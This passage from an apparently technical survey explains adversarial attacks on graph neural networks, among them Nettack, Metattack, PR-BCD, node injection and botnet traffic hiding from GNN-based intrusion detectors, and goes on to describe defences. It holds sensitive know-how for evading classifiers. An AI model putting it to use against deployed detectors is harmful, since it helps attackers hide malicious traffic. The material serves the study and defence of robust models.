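| Q | "theorem" | 0 | 0.222 |
| R | "theorem" | 0 | 0.136 |
| **Score for neural networks** | | **1.00** | **0.73** |
| **Score for theory** | | **0.50** | **0.75** |

The weights are the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$. Before the attack, the target and P each have degree 2, counting the link to themselves, so every entry of $\hat{A}$ for this pair is 1/2, and so is every entry of $\hat{A}^2$. The new link raises the degrees of the target and Q to 3. A two-step walk from the target to Q can either stay at the target and then move to Q, or move to Q and then stay there. Each walk contributes $1/3 \times 1/3$, for a total of 0.222. The other weights follow in the same way.

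The new link changes the label from neural networks to theory in two ways. It brings in the word "theorem" from Q and, one step further away, from R. It also reduces the weight of P, because the target now has more neighbours.

A well-connected target is much harder to flip. If it has nine neighbours like P instead of one, neural networks lead by 1.21 before the attack and still lead by 0.99 after the same added link. The attacker needs eight such links, each to a separate pair like Q and R, to change the label. In general, the weight of node $j$ in the target's average is

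$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t \tilde{d}_j}} \sum_{k} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_k},$$

where the sum runs over every node $k$ with links to both $t$ and $j$, and each node counts as linked to itself. If the target has many links, a new neighbour gets a small weight and has many old neighbours to compete with. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, used a similar expression to infer that Nettack tends to add neighbours that have few links themselves, and to create common neighbours.

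Zügner and colleagues therefore set the budget by degree. The attacker can make $d_t + 2$ changes for a target with $d_t$ links, which gives three changes for the first target above and eleven for the second. This budget is generous because the attacker can always add more links than the target originally had, which may be enough to put a paper's true label in doubt.

### Choosing the changes

Even on the surrogate, finding the best combination of changes is too hard, so Nettack picks them one at a time:

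1. List every link that the attacker may add or remove, and every word that the attacker may add to or remove from a controlled node.
2. Discard the changes that would fail the tests of unnoticeability.
3. For each remaining change, compute what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after making it.
4. Make the change with the highest value, and repeat until the budget runs out.

This greedy search can miss two changes that only work together, but it is fast. For words it needs no trial changes, because the surrogate is linear in $X$. Flipping word $i$ at node $u$ from 0 to 1 raises the lead of wrong class $c$ by exactly

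$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\,(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}),$$

and flipping it from 1 to 0 lowers the lead by the same amount. The first factor measures how strongly node $u$ influences the target, and the second how strongly the word favours the wrong class.

A link is more complicated because it changes $\hat{A}^2$ itself. But adding or removing a link between $m$ and $n$ changes the degrees of only those two nodes, so most of the old calculation remains valid. One can write the update as

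$$[\hat{A}'^2]_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}'_t \tilde{d}'_j}} \left( \sqrt{\tilde{d}_t \tilde{d}_j}\,[\hat{A}^2]_{tj} + \sum_{k \in \{m,n\}} \left( \frac{\tilde{a}'_{tk}\tilde{a}'_{kj}}{\tilde{d}'_k} - \frac{\tilde{a}_{tk}\tilde{a}_{kj}}{\tilde{d}_k} \right) \right),$$

where $\tilde{a}$ stands for the entries of $\tilde{A}$ and a prime marks values after the change. However large the graph, updating one weight takes the same few operations. In the example, the target's own weight was 1/2, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2 \times 2}$ gives 1. The new link changes the target's term in the sum from 1/2 to 1/3 and adds a term of 1/3 for Q. Dividing the resulting 7/6 by $\sqrt{3 \times 3}$ gives 7/18, the 0.389 in the table. Only nodes within two links of the target have a weight above zero, so there are few weights to update.

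### Two tests of unnoticeability

The first test compares the degrees of all nodes before and after the attack. In many real networks, the number of nodes with $d$ links falls roughly as a power law, $d^{-\alpha}$. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes that have at least $d_{\min}$ links:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n \left[ \sum_i \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \frac{1}{2}} \right]^{-1}.$$

It then computes how well a power law with this exponent fits the list of degrees $D$, using the log-likelihood

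$$l(D) = n \ln \alpha + n \alpha \ln d_{\min} - (\alpha + 1) \sum_i \ln d_i.$$

The 2018 paper had a plus sign before the last term, which Zügner and colleagues corrected in an erratum. They fixed their code in December 2021, so the original experiments probably used the wrong sign. The test comes from Bessi's *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (2015), which has the same wrong sign in the log-likelihood, although the likelihood above it is correct. A smaller mismatch remains, because the estimate of $\alpha$ is for a power law $d^{-\alpha}$, while the likelihood is for $d^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

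Finally, Nettack asks whether two separate power laws fit the old degrees $D_0$ and the new degrees $D'$ much better than a single law fits both lists together:

$$\Lambda = 2\,l(D_0) + 2\,l(D') - 2\,l(D_0 \cup D').$$

Nettack accepts a link change only if $\Lambda$ is below 0.004. This limit is less strict than it seems. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time, but the altered graph shares nearly all its links with the original, and $\Lambda$ is exactly zero before the first change. The test also covers the graph as a whole, so it may pass a graph in which the target itself looks unusual. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on measurements of the target and its surroundings, such as its degree, and a single measurement was enough to recognise Nettack's targets with an accuracy above 0.75.

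The second test concerns added words. Removing a word always passes, because it creates no new combination. To test a new word, imagine picking one of the paper's original words at random, then picking at random one of the words that have appeared with it in any paper. Nettack allows the new word only if this procedure would pick it with a high enough probability. If $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, $E_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with $j$, the condition is

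$$\frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{1}{d_j}.$$

The right-hand side is half the highest probability any word could have. Suppose a paper contains two words, a specialised one that has appeared with 10 others and a common one that has appeared with 1,000. The threshold is then about 0.025. A new word that has appeared with the specialised word but not the common one has a probability of 0.05 and passes, while a new word that has appeared with only the common one has a probability of 0.0005 and fails.

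Without the test, Nettack added words that never occurred in the paper's class, such as "david" for neural networks and "chemical" for probabilistic models. With the test, the most frequent additions to neural network papers included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". These words are less conspicuous, but they also make the paper slightly more like one on probabilistic models. The attack still succeeded on the surrogate with both tests applied.

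### How often the label flipped

Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs. In each of five random splits, they picked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margins, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 at random. For indirect attacks, the attacker controlled five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. After each attack, the team trained the final model on the altered graph. The table gives the share of targets that this model classified correctly.

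| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, column network | Cora-ML, DeepWalk | CiteSeer, GCN | PolBlogs, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, direct | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

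The direct attack made the GCN misclassify almost every target on Cora-ML. The random links also connected directly to the target, always from nodes of another class, but 61% of the targets kept their correct label. Giving a paper more neighbours from other subjects than from its own is therefore often not enough to change its label, and most of Nettack's success comes from choosing the right links. PolBlogs has only two classes, so all random links there favour the same wrong label, which probably explains why they worked much better.

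The indirect attack was much weaker. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 67% of targets correctly after the attack, so carefully chosen changes to other nodes did less damage than random links attached to the target. The attack still flipped about a quarter of the targets that the GCN had classified correctly, although the attacker controlled only five nodes.

FGSM, adapted to flip whole links, came close to Nettack on Cora-ML but not on PolBlogs, and Nettack did better in every column of the results table. Gradients are therefore more useful on graphs than the argument about discreteness suggests.

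The attacks also transferred to two models quite unlike the surrogate. One was a column network, which is another kind of graph network. The other was DeepWalk, which learns a description of each node from random walks along the links, without using features. On Cora-ML, the direct attack cut DeepWalk's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.02. Strangely, the indirect attack raised DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs from 0.63 to 0.91, and Zügner and colleagues do not explain why.

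The team also grouped the targets by degree. After a direct attack, 0.3% of those with one to five links were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of those with at least 100. The difference seems small only because the attack's budget grows with degree, from three changes for a target with one link to 102 for a target with 100.

An attacker does not need to know the whole graph. The team gave Nettack only the part closest to the target, trained the surrogate on that part, and then made the chosen changes in the full graph. Direct attacks still did considerable damage when Nettack had access to only 10% of Cora-ML, although they needed more changes. Indirect attacks needed about 75% of the graph.

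### An attacker that learns by trial and error

Nettack needs the graph and some labels, but it never queries the model under attack. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, which learns which links to change by trying changes and querying the trained model for the resulting label. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. RL-S2V changes a fixed number of links one after another, then receives a reward of 1 if the model mislabels the target and −1 if it does not.

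From these rewards the program learns a function $Q$, which estimates the final reward that each possible change will lead to. Cora's 3.7 million pairs of nodes are too many to score at every step. Dai and colleagues therefore split each choice into two. The attacker first picks one end of the link, $a_1$, and then the other, $a_2$, with a separate function for each:

$$Q_1(s, a_1) = \max_{a_2} Q_2(s, a_1, a_2),$$

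where $s$ is the graph as altered so far. This takes about 5,400 scores for Cora instead of millions. Both functions are themselves graph neural networks, so what they learn from some targets can carry over to others.

On citation graphs, the team let the attacker delete only one link, within two steps of the target, and did not retrain the model. The upper group in the table contains 1,000 papers for which the attacker could query the model. The lower group contains 500 other papers, for which the attacker had to rely on what it had already learned.

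| Targets | Attack | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With queries | None | 81.0% | 71.6% |
| | Random deletion | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| | RL-S2V | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| | Best possible deletion | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| Without queries | None | 80.2% | 72.6% |
| | Random deletion | 78.4% | 68.0% |
| | RL-S2V | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| | Best possible deletion | 70.8% | 62.6% |

With queries, the learned attack was almost as good as trying every deletion. This is a modest achievement, since there are few links to try near most papers, and a simple attack that follows the gradient did about as well, reducing accuracy on Cora to 71.3%. The results without queries are more interesting, because the attack achieved more than half of the largest possible drop on Cora without ever querying the model about these papers.

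This 10-point drop is not directly comparable to Nettack's 89 because Nettack could make several changes, could add links and alter words, and started from targets that its surrogate already classified correctly. Dai and colleagues report that deleting two links would have lowered accuracy to 60% or less. They decided against it because papers in these graphs have few links, and removing two might change the correct label.

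In another experiment, they trained a graph network to count the separate pieces of a random graph, which had one, two or three. A simple program can count them exactly, so the attacker was allowed only changes that kept the true number the same. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, a network with four layers of message passing had 97.5% accuracy. Random changes reduced this to 82.8%, and RL-S2V reduced it to 58.7%. The errors therefore can't come from changes to the true label, a possibility that is hard to exclude for citation graphs.

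### The separation principle

Both attacks search for good changes, and neither search comes with a guarantee that it finds the best ones. More recently, Mafi and colleagues showed that for changes to features, the linear surrogate needs no search. They ask which perturbation of all the nodes' features moves the outputs of an $L$-layer linear GCN furthest:

$$\max_{\Delta X} \|\hat{A}^L \, \Delta X \, W\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} (\Delta X_{ij})^2 \le \gamma.$$

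The norm here is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The solution is

$$\Delta X^*_{ij} = \sqrt{\gamma} \; \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{d}_i}{\sum_k \tilde{d}_k}} \; w_j,$$

where $w$ is the direction in feature space, with length 1, that $W$ stretches most. The graph determines only how far each node's features move, and the weights determine only the direction, which is the same for every node. The team calls this the separation principle.

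No other perturbation of the same size can do better than the formula's, because it reaches two limits at once. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ never makes a vector longer, and it leaves the vector with entries $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i}$ unchanged, so it does not shrink a perturbation spread over the nodes in these proportions, however many layers there are. The weights can then stretch the perturbation by at most the largest singular value of $W$, and they do so if it points along $w$.

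A paper with 24 links gets a perturbation 2.5 times as long as the one for a paper with three links ($\sqrt{25}$ against $\sqrt{4}$). This is consistent with the finding that low-degree nodes are easiest to flip. A well-connected node is a good place to make changes because it passes them on to many others, but its own label is harder to flip because many neighbours support it.

Mafi and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary GCNs, with the ReLU restored. The next table compares the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, from the formula and from gradient attacks of the same size. Each perturbation has a total length of 10 across the whole feature matrix. On a graph with only binary features, flipping 100 words gives a perturbation of that length.

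| Graph | Features | Formula | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Binary | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | Binary | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | Continuous | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage on all four graphs, so the exact solution for the linear model is not the worst case for the real model. The exact solution did better than PGD on average on three small graphs where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, but those graphs don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

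Both parts of the formula matter, but the direction matters more than the amount at each node. On Cora-ML, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.1% under the full formula and to 74.3% with the right direction but random amounts. With the right amounts but a random direction, it was 85.4%. The random amounts had random signs, so their effects partly cancelled. Spreading the perturbation evenly over all nodes is a fairer test of what degree adds, and it weakened the attack by only 3 to 10 points across the four graphs.

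On the graphs with continuous features, the formula's perturbations lost at most 3% of their effect when transferred to four other graph architectures. The team had predicted this, because the degrees are the same for every model. But PGD and the single gradient step transferred about equally well there, so the result is weak evidence for the principle. On Cora and CiteSeer, the formula's perturbations kept between 20% and 73% of their effect, less than those of either gradient attack.

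The linear model omits the ReLU, so reversing the perturbation's sign doesn't change its strength. In a real GCN it does, so Mafi and colleagues tried both signs and kept the better one. They also state that the linear solution is an upper bound on what any attack of the same size can do to the real network, because a ReLU never magnifies a difference, but this does not follow. Suppose the first layer turns a feature $x$ into $x$ and $-x$, and the second layer adds the two. Without the ReLU the output is always zero, so the supposed bound is zero, but with the ReLU the output is $|x|$, which an attacker can change. The formula also adds fractional amounts to word features, although a word is either in a paper or not.

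The team derived a version for a single target that flips whole words. On Cora, five flips in the target's own features changed 23.0% of the labels, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to features. The new attack took 5 milliseconds and Nettack took 352. Both methods rank flips by the same product, the node's influence on the target times how strongly the word is associated with the wrong class, so the higher success rate must come from another difference, possibly that the new attack uses the weights of the GCN under attack while Nettack trains its own surrogate.

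Both methods flipped fewer than a quarter of the labels this way. Zügner and colleagues had already found that changing links moves the surrogate's output more than changing words does, and the separation principle does not cover links. Changing the features leaves $\hat{A}^L$ fixed, but adding a link changes $\hat{A}$ itself and the degrees the formula depends on.

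## Metattack: lowering accuracy across a whole graph

Nettack runs a separate search for every node it attacks. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, instead searches for one set of link changes that raises a classifier's error rate across the whole graph. It poisons the graph before anyone trains a classifier on it. The attacker knows all the features and links, and the labels of the training nodes, but nothing about the classifier.

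### A training run for every candidate

The attacker wants the altered graph $A'$ that leaves the trained classifier with the highest loss:

$$\max_{A'} \; L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*, A') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, A').$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual loss on the labelled nodes, $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, and $A'$ may differ from $A$ in at most $\Delta$ links. The problem is hard because one optimisation sits inside another, so the attacker has to train a classifier on a candidate graph to find out how harmful it is. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the links allows 399 changes among 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and the number of possible combinations has more than 1,700 digits.

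The attacker also doesn't know the labels of the unlabelled nodes, which are the ones it wants the classifier to get wrong. One option is to raise the loss on the labelled nodes, since a classifier that can't fit its own training data will probably do badly on other nodes too. The other is self-training, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on the original graph and treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as correct labels. These predictions are used only in $L_{\text{atk}}$, and the surrogate still trains on the real labels.

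### Differentiating through the training steps

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers already knew how to tune hyperparameters using gradients, which measure how a small change to a setting would affect the loss after training. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and tune it to increase that loss.

Their surrogate is the linearised GCN from Nettack. It trains by gradient descent, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$, so the weights after $T$ steps depend on the graph through every earlier step. The meta-gradient includes this dependence:

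$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

The second term can matter a lot. Suppose a node's score is $aw$, where $a$ is the strength of a link and $w$ is a weight that training sets to $a/2$. At $a = 1$ the weight is 0.5, so an attacker who treats the weight as fixed computes a slope of 0.5. But changing $a$ also changes $w$, so the score is $a^2/2$ and its slope at $a = 1$ is 1.

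The self-training version of the attack goes as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Give each pair $(u,v)$ the score $\nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}\,(1 - 2A_{uv})$.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score that passes the checks, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

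The factor in step 4 is 1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, because removing a link lowers its entry. An existing link with a slope of −3 therefore scores 3 and ranks above a missing link with a slope of 2. The checks are Nettack's test of the degree distribution and a rule that no node may lose its last link.

The attack computes a gradient for each of the $N^2$ entries of the matrix and stores the weights from every training step, so its memory use grows as $N^2 + T|\theta|$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. Zügner and Günnemann say this limits the attack to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. They also tried an approximation that adds up the gradients from the individual training steps without tracing how each step affects the next. It doesn't have to store the weights from every step, but it still needs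 the $N^2$ gradients.

### What 5% of the links can do

The next table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph. The 5% budget is 399 links on Cora-ML, 188 on CiteSeer and 836 on PolBlogs. DICE is a simple baseline that uses all the true labels to remove random links within classes and add random links between them.

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
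|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Gradient with the trained weights held fixed | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack, loss on labelled nodes | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Metattack, self-training | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The attack has little effect when the weights are held fixed, so tracing the training steps is worth the effort. Metattack lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, far less than Nettack's 89, but it could make only one change for every seven nodes of Cora-ML, while Nettack could make at least three for each target. On Cora-ML, the self-training version barely affected the error with a budget of 1% (17.0%), but raised it to 34.5% with a budget of 10%.

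The attack transferred unevenly to other models. On PolBlogs, the error rate of DeepWalk, which uses only the links, rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing at random between the two classes. On CiteSeer, its error rate didn't rise.

On the original CiteSeer graph, the GCN was more accurate than logistic regression on the features alone. After Metattack changed 5% of the links, the GCN was less accurate than this baseline, so its users would have done better to ignore the links. CiteSeer favours the attacker, however, because its links added little accuracy to begin with. The GCN's accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 65.4%, and the baseline must lie between these figures, so the links added at most about six percentage points. On Cora they added about 24.

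Metattack lowers accuracy almost entirely by leading training to bad weights. In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, trained weights on the original and altered graphs, and tested each set of weights on both graphs. Weights from the original graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the altered one. Weights from the altered graph scored only 52%, even on the original graph, so restoring the links after training would not repair the model.

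### Which links it changes

On Cora-ML, the changes fell into four groups:

| | Nodes of the same class | Nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Links added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Links removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Adding a link between papers on different subjects mixes the wrong words into both papers' averages, which gives the classifier evidence for a wrong label. Deleting a link removes one of several neighbours that support the right label. An attacker also has far more links to add than to remove, since only about one pair of papers in 500 is linked. Papers on different subjects tend to have few words in common, so some defences use low word overlap to find and remove suspicious links.

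But this can't be the full explanation, because DICE follows the same rule every time, with perfect knowledge of the labels, and adds only 1.4 points to the error on Cora-ML. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added links with ordinary ones and found them only slightly more likely to connect nodes that have few links and are far apart. They don't explain what makes the added links so harmful.

### Fractional links

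If the attacker knows the trained weights and changes the graph afterwards, no training run is needed and the problem has only one level. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, solved this version with PGD. They give each pair of nodes a variable $s_i$, where 1 means flipping the pair and 0 means leaving it alone, and let it take any value in between:

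$$\max_{s} \; L_{\text{atk}}(\theta, A'(s)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le \Delta, \quad 0 \le s_i \le 1.$$

Each step moves all the variables along the gradient and then projects them back into the budget. The projection subtracts the same amount from every variable, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, if the budget is one link and the variables are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, subtracting 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.4 and -0.2. The last is set to 0, so the variables add up to 1.

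After 200 steps, the attack must convert its variables back into whole links. It uses each variable as the probability of flipping the link between that pair of nodes, draws 20 random graphs, and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

Changing 5% of the links this way raised a GCN's error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack that flips one link at a time reached 25.2%, probably because it can't undo an early flip. Metattack's changes reached only 22.7%, as expected, because Metattack works through training and this model was fixed. Xu and colleagues also built a version for models that retrain, which alternates between updating the weights and updating the links, and it did about as well as Metattack.

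Gradients therefore seem to work better on graphs when the attack takes many small steps and rounds to whole links only at the end.

### From thousands of nodes to millions

The relaxed attack still needs a variable for every pair of nodes. The adjacency matrix of PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, takes 1.56 gigabytes when stored in full, and an attack needs about 20 gigabytes. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million items on sale, the matrix alone would take 24 terabytes.

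Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this by working on a small random sample of pairs at a time. Their method has the unwieldy name of projected randomised block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD:

1. Draw a random block of pairs, somewhat larger than the budget.
2. Take a PGD step on the variables of these pairs only.
3. Keep the pairs whose variables have grown, and replace the rest with new random pairs. At least half the block changes each time.
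4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the ones that remain.
5. Draw whole links from the final probabilities, as before.

The extra memory depends on the size of the block rather than the number of pairs. On a large graph most pairs never enter the block, but this seems to weaken the attack only slightly, because many links are nearly as damaging as the best ones. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10%, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD on the full matrix lowered it to 66.2%.

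Geisler and colleagues also found that cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking many nodes with a shared budget. Its slope with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. A node that is already wrong, with $p = 0.01$, therefore attracts ten times as much effort as a correct one with $p = 0.9$, although pushing it further gains nothing. They replaced cross-entropy with

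$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} Z_c - Z_y\right),$$

which is steepest at the decision boundary and nearly flat far from it on either side. The attack then concentrates on nodes that it can still flip cheaply. Losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

On Products, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a network achieves from the features alone. This repeats the CiteSeer result on a graph a thousand times larger, and without any retraining. But Products has about 62 million links, so 2% means more than a million changes. The team also attacked single nodes on graphs as large as a citation network of 111 million papers. On that graph, limiting the number of link changes to a quarter of the target's link count still allowed the attack to change the classification of about 90% of targets.

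PR-BCD has become a standard tool. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses the same sampling to poison larger graphs, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to networks of financial transactions.

### Who could make these changes?

Metattack requires little knowledge of the model, but it assumes the attacker can see the graph and change links anywhere in it. Citation graphs are public, so seeing one is easy. Changing 399 links, however, means editing other people's reference lists, which only someone with access to the database could do. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, a 10% budget still raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, but it had almost no effect on CiteSeer.

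The relaxed attacks assume the same power over links, and also knowledge of the weights. Geisler and colleagues defend this assumption as a way for a model's owner to measure its worst case. That seems right, but the assumption makes their figures a poor guide to what an outsider could do. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that full access to the model is often unrealistic, and they give their attackers the training data and labels but not the weights.

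Their benchmark of over 453,000 experiments covers attacks on single nodes. With one changed link on Cora, Nettack flipped 29.6% of a GCN's targets without retraining and 33.5% with retraining, so it matters little whether these attacks come before or after training. They also found that the choice of targets and how carefully the victim model was trained can change which attack looks best. Many published comparisons use too few well-connected nodes, which are the hardest to flip.

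### Adding nodes instead of changing links

On most platforms, an outsider can't edit existing accounts or their links but can open new accounts. Node injection models this attacker, who may add nodes and link them to existing ones but can't change the original graph. NIPA, an early method, was a poisoning attack. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), it adds unconnected fake nodes, then uses reinforcement learning to choose their links and labels one at a time. More recent attacks, such as the one in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), learn by querying the trained model for its scores.

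Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, need only one query and no learning. Their injected nodes have no features at all, but they still do damage by acting as relays between real nodes that had no connection. Let $B$ hold the weights of the links between real and injected nodes, and let $H = XW$ hold the scores that each real node would get from its own features. In a two-layer linear GCN, ignoring the effect on degrees, the outputs of the real nodes change by

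$$B B^\top H.$$

For a fixed sum of squared weights, this change is largest when every column of $B$ is proportional to the main eigenvector of $HH^\top$. The attacker can't see $H$, so the attack uses the model's outputs $Z$ instead.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a linear GCN lost. The number of injected nodes is given as a percentage of the original number of nodes.

| Graph | PEANUT, 1% | Random weights, 1% | PEANUT, 5% | Random weights, 5% |
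|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.7 | 0.9 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| CiteSeer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| PubMed | 6.3 | 7.9 | 35.5 | 29.4 |

Random weights did nearly as well as the eigenvector at 5% and slightly better at 1%. At 5% on Cora, they did more damage than four more elaborate injection attacks, which lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Most of the damage must therefore come from what the attacker is allowed to do. The budget is generous because it limits the sum of *squared* weights, so many tiny weights use little of it. With 135 injected nodes on Cora, the attacker can give each of about 366,000 possible new links a weight of 0.04 and stay within the budget. Those weights add up to nearly 15,000, almost three times the number of links in the original graph.

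The attacker also has to see the outputs for every node and submit fractional links. Kohli and Sikdar point out that common software accepts such links without checking them. This is probably the most useful finding in the paper, because the problem is easy to fix. A social network records a friendship as present or absent, so an attacker could not enter a link with a weight of 0.04. Road networks for traffic forecasting do use weighted links, and the attack increased prediction errors there too.

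GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours instead of adding them up as other designs do, lost only 3 points on Cora when the injected nodes were empty, but it lost 54.5 points when they carried random features.

### Hiding botnet traffic

Network intrusion detection is one of the few settings where researchers have worked out what an attacker could really do to the graph. The nodes are network endpoints, the links are recorded flows of traffic between them, and the classifier labels each flow as harmless or malicious. In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) assume an attacker who has taken over at least one machine inside the network. This attacker can add a link by sending a single packet, and can add a node by contacting a new device. Venturi and colleagues rule out deletions because removing a link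 would require access to the system that records the traffic, which is one of the best-protected parts of the network.

The malicious traffic doesn't change, so its true label can't change either. It is harder to guarantee that labels stay the same in a citation graph. Venturi and colleagues found that a single new communication from the compromised machines drastically reduced detection in most cases.

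*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these attacks with an attacker who can't see the model, the graph or the predictions. Adding between 1 and 20 harmless flows from compromised machines to random ones reduced the detection rate for traffic from a botnet called Menti from 100% to an average of 2.7%. Adding malicious flows worked less well, because a large number of them forms a pattern that the detector recognises. Adding new nodes worked least well and had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100. In this setting, the realistic danger therefore comes from new links between existing machines.

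Menti was among the worst cases. In the same paper, Galli and colleagues continued training the detector on graphs in which they had moved harmless flows to machines with few connections, and its detection rate for Menti under attack rose to 92.6%. However, this training imitated the kind of change that the attack makes, and they did not design a new attack against the retrained detector.

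## Defences for graph networks and the attacks designed against them

Most of Metattack's changes added links between papers on different subjects. The early defences for graph networks tried to find such links and remove them or reduce their effect.

Jaccard-GCN compares the words of the two papers that each link connects. It divides the number of words they share by the number that occur in either paper, and deletes the link if the result is below a threshold. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, score 4/36, or about 0.11. An ordinary GCN then uses the remaining links.

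SVD-GCN filters the adjacency matrix without using the words in the papers. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size, and the defence keeps only the largest ones. This preserves dense groups of papers that cite each other but mostly removes stray links between otherwise unrelated papers. The defence is based on the observation that Nettack's changes mainly affect the small patterns.

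Pro-GNN learns the strengths of the graph's links along with the network's weights. It penalises a graph that strays from the original, has many links, has a high-rank adjacency matrix, or links nodes with different features. GNNGuard compares each node's current representation with those of its neighbours at every layer. It ignores neighbours whose cosine similarity to the node is below 0.1 and weights the others by their similarity.

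Another approach keeps the suspicious neighbours but replaces the average with a statistic that is harder to shift, such as the median. Suppose a node's four neighbours have hidden scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the correct class, so that the mean and the median are both 2. If an attacker links the node to a fifth neighbour with a score of −18, the mean falls to −2 but the median stays at 2. A bad neighbour with a more extreme score would move the mean further, but an attacker needs about as many bad neighbours as good ones to move the median far.

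Soft-Median-GDC, from the same paper as the PR-BCD attack, uses a smooth version of this idea, giving neighbours less weight the further they are from the median. It also replaces each node's links with weighted connections to the 64 nodes that a random walk from it is most likely to visit.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

By 2018, adaptive attacks had broken many image defences, but graph researchers mostly kept testing their defences with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences by type. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each type, and they reported every result. Besides the five defences above, they tested RGCN and GRAND. RGCN describes each node by a normal distribution and gives uncertain features less weight.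 GRAND trains on several copies of the data, each with some nodes' features set to zero, and rewards the network for giving the same answer on all of them.

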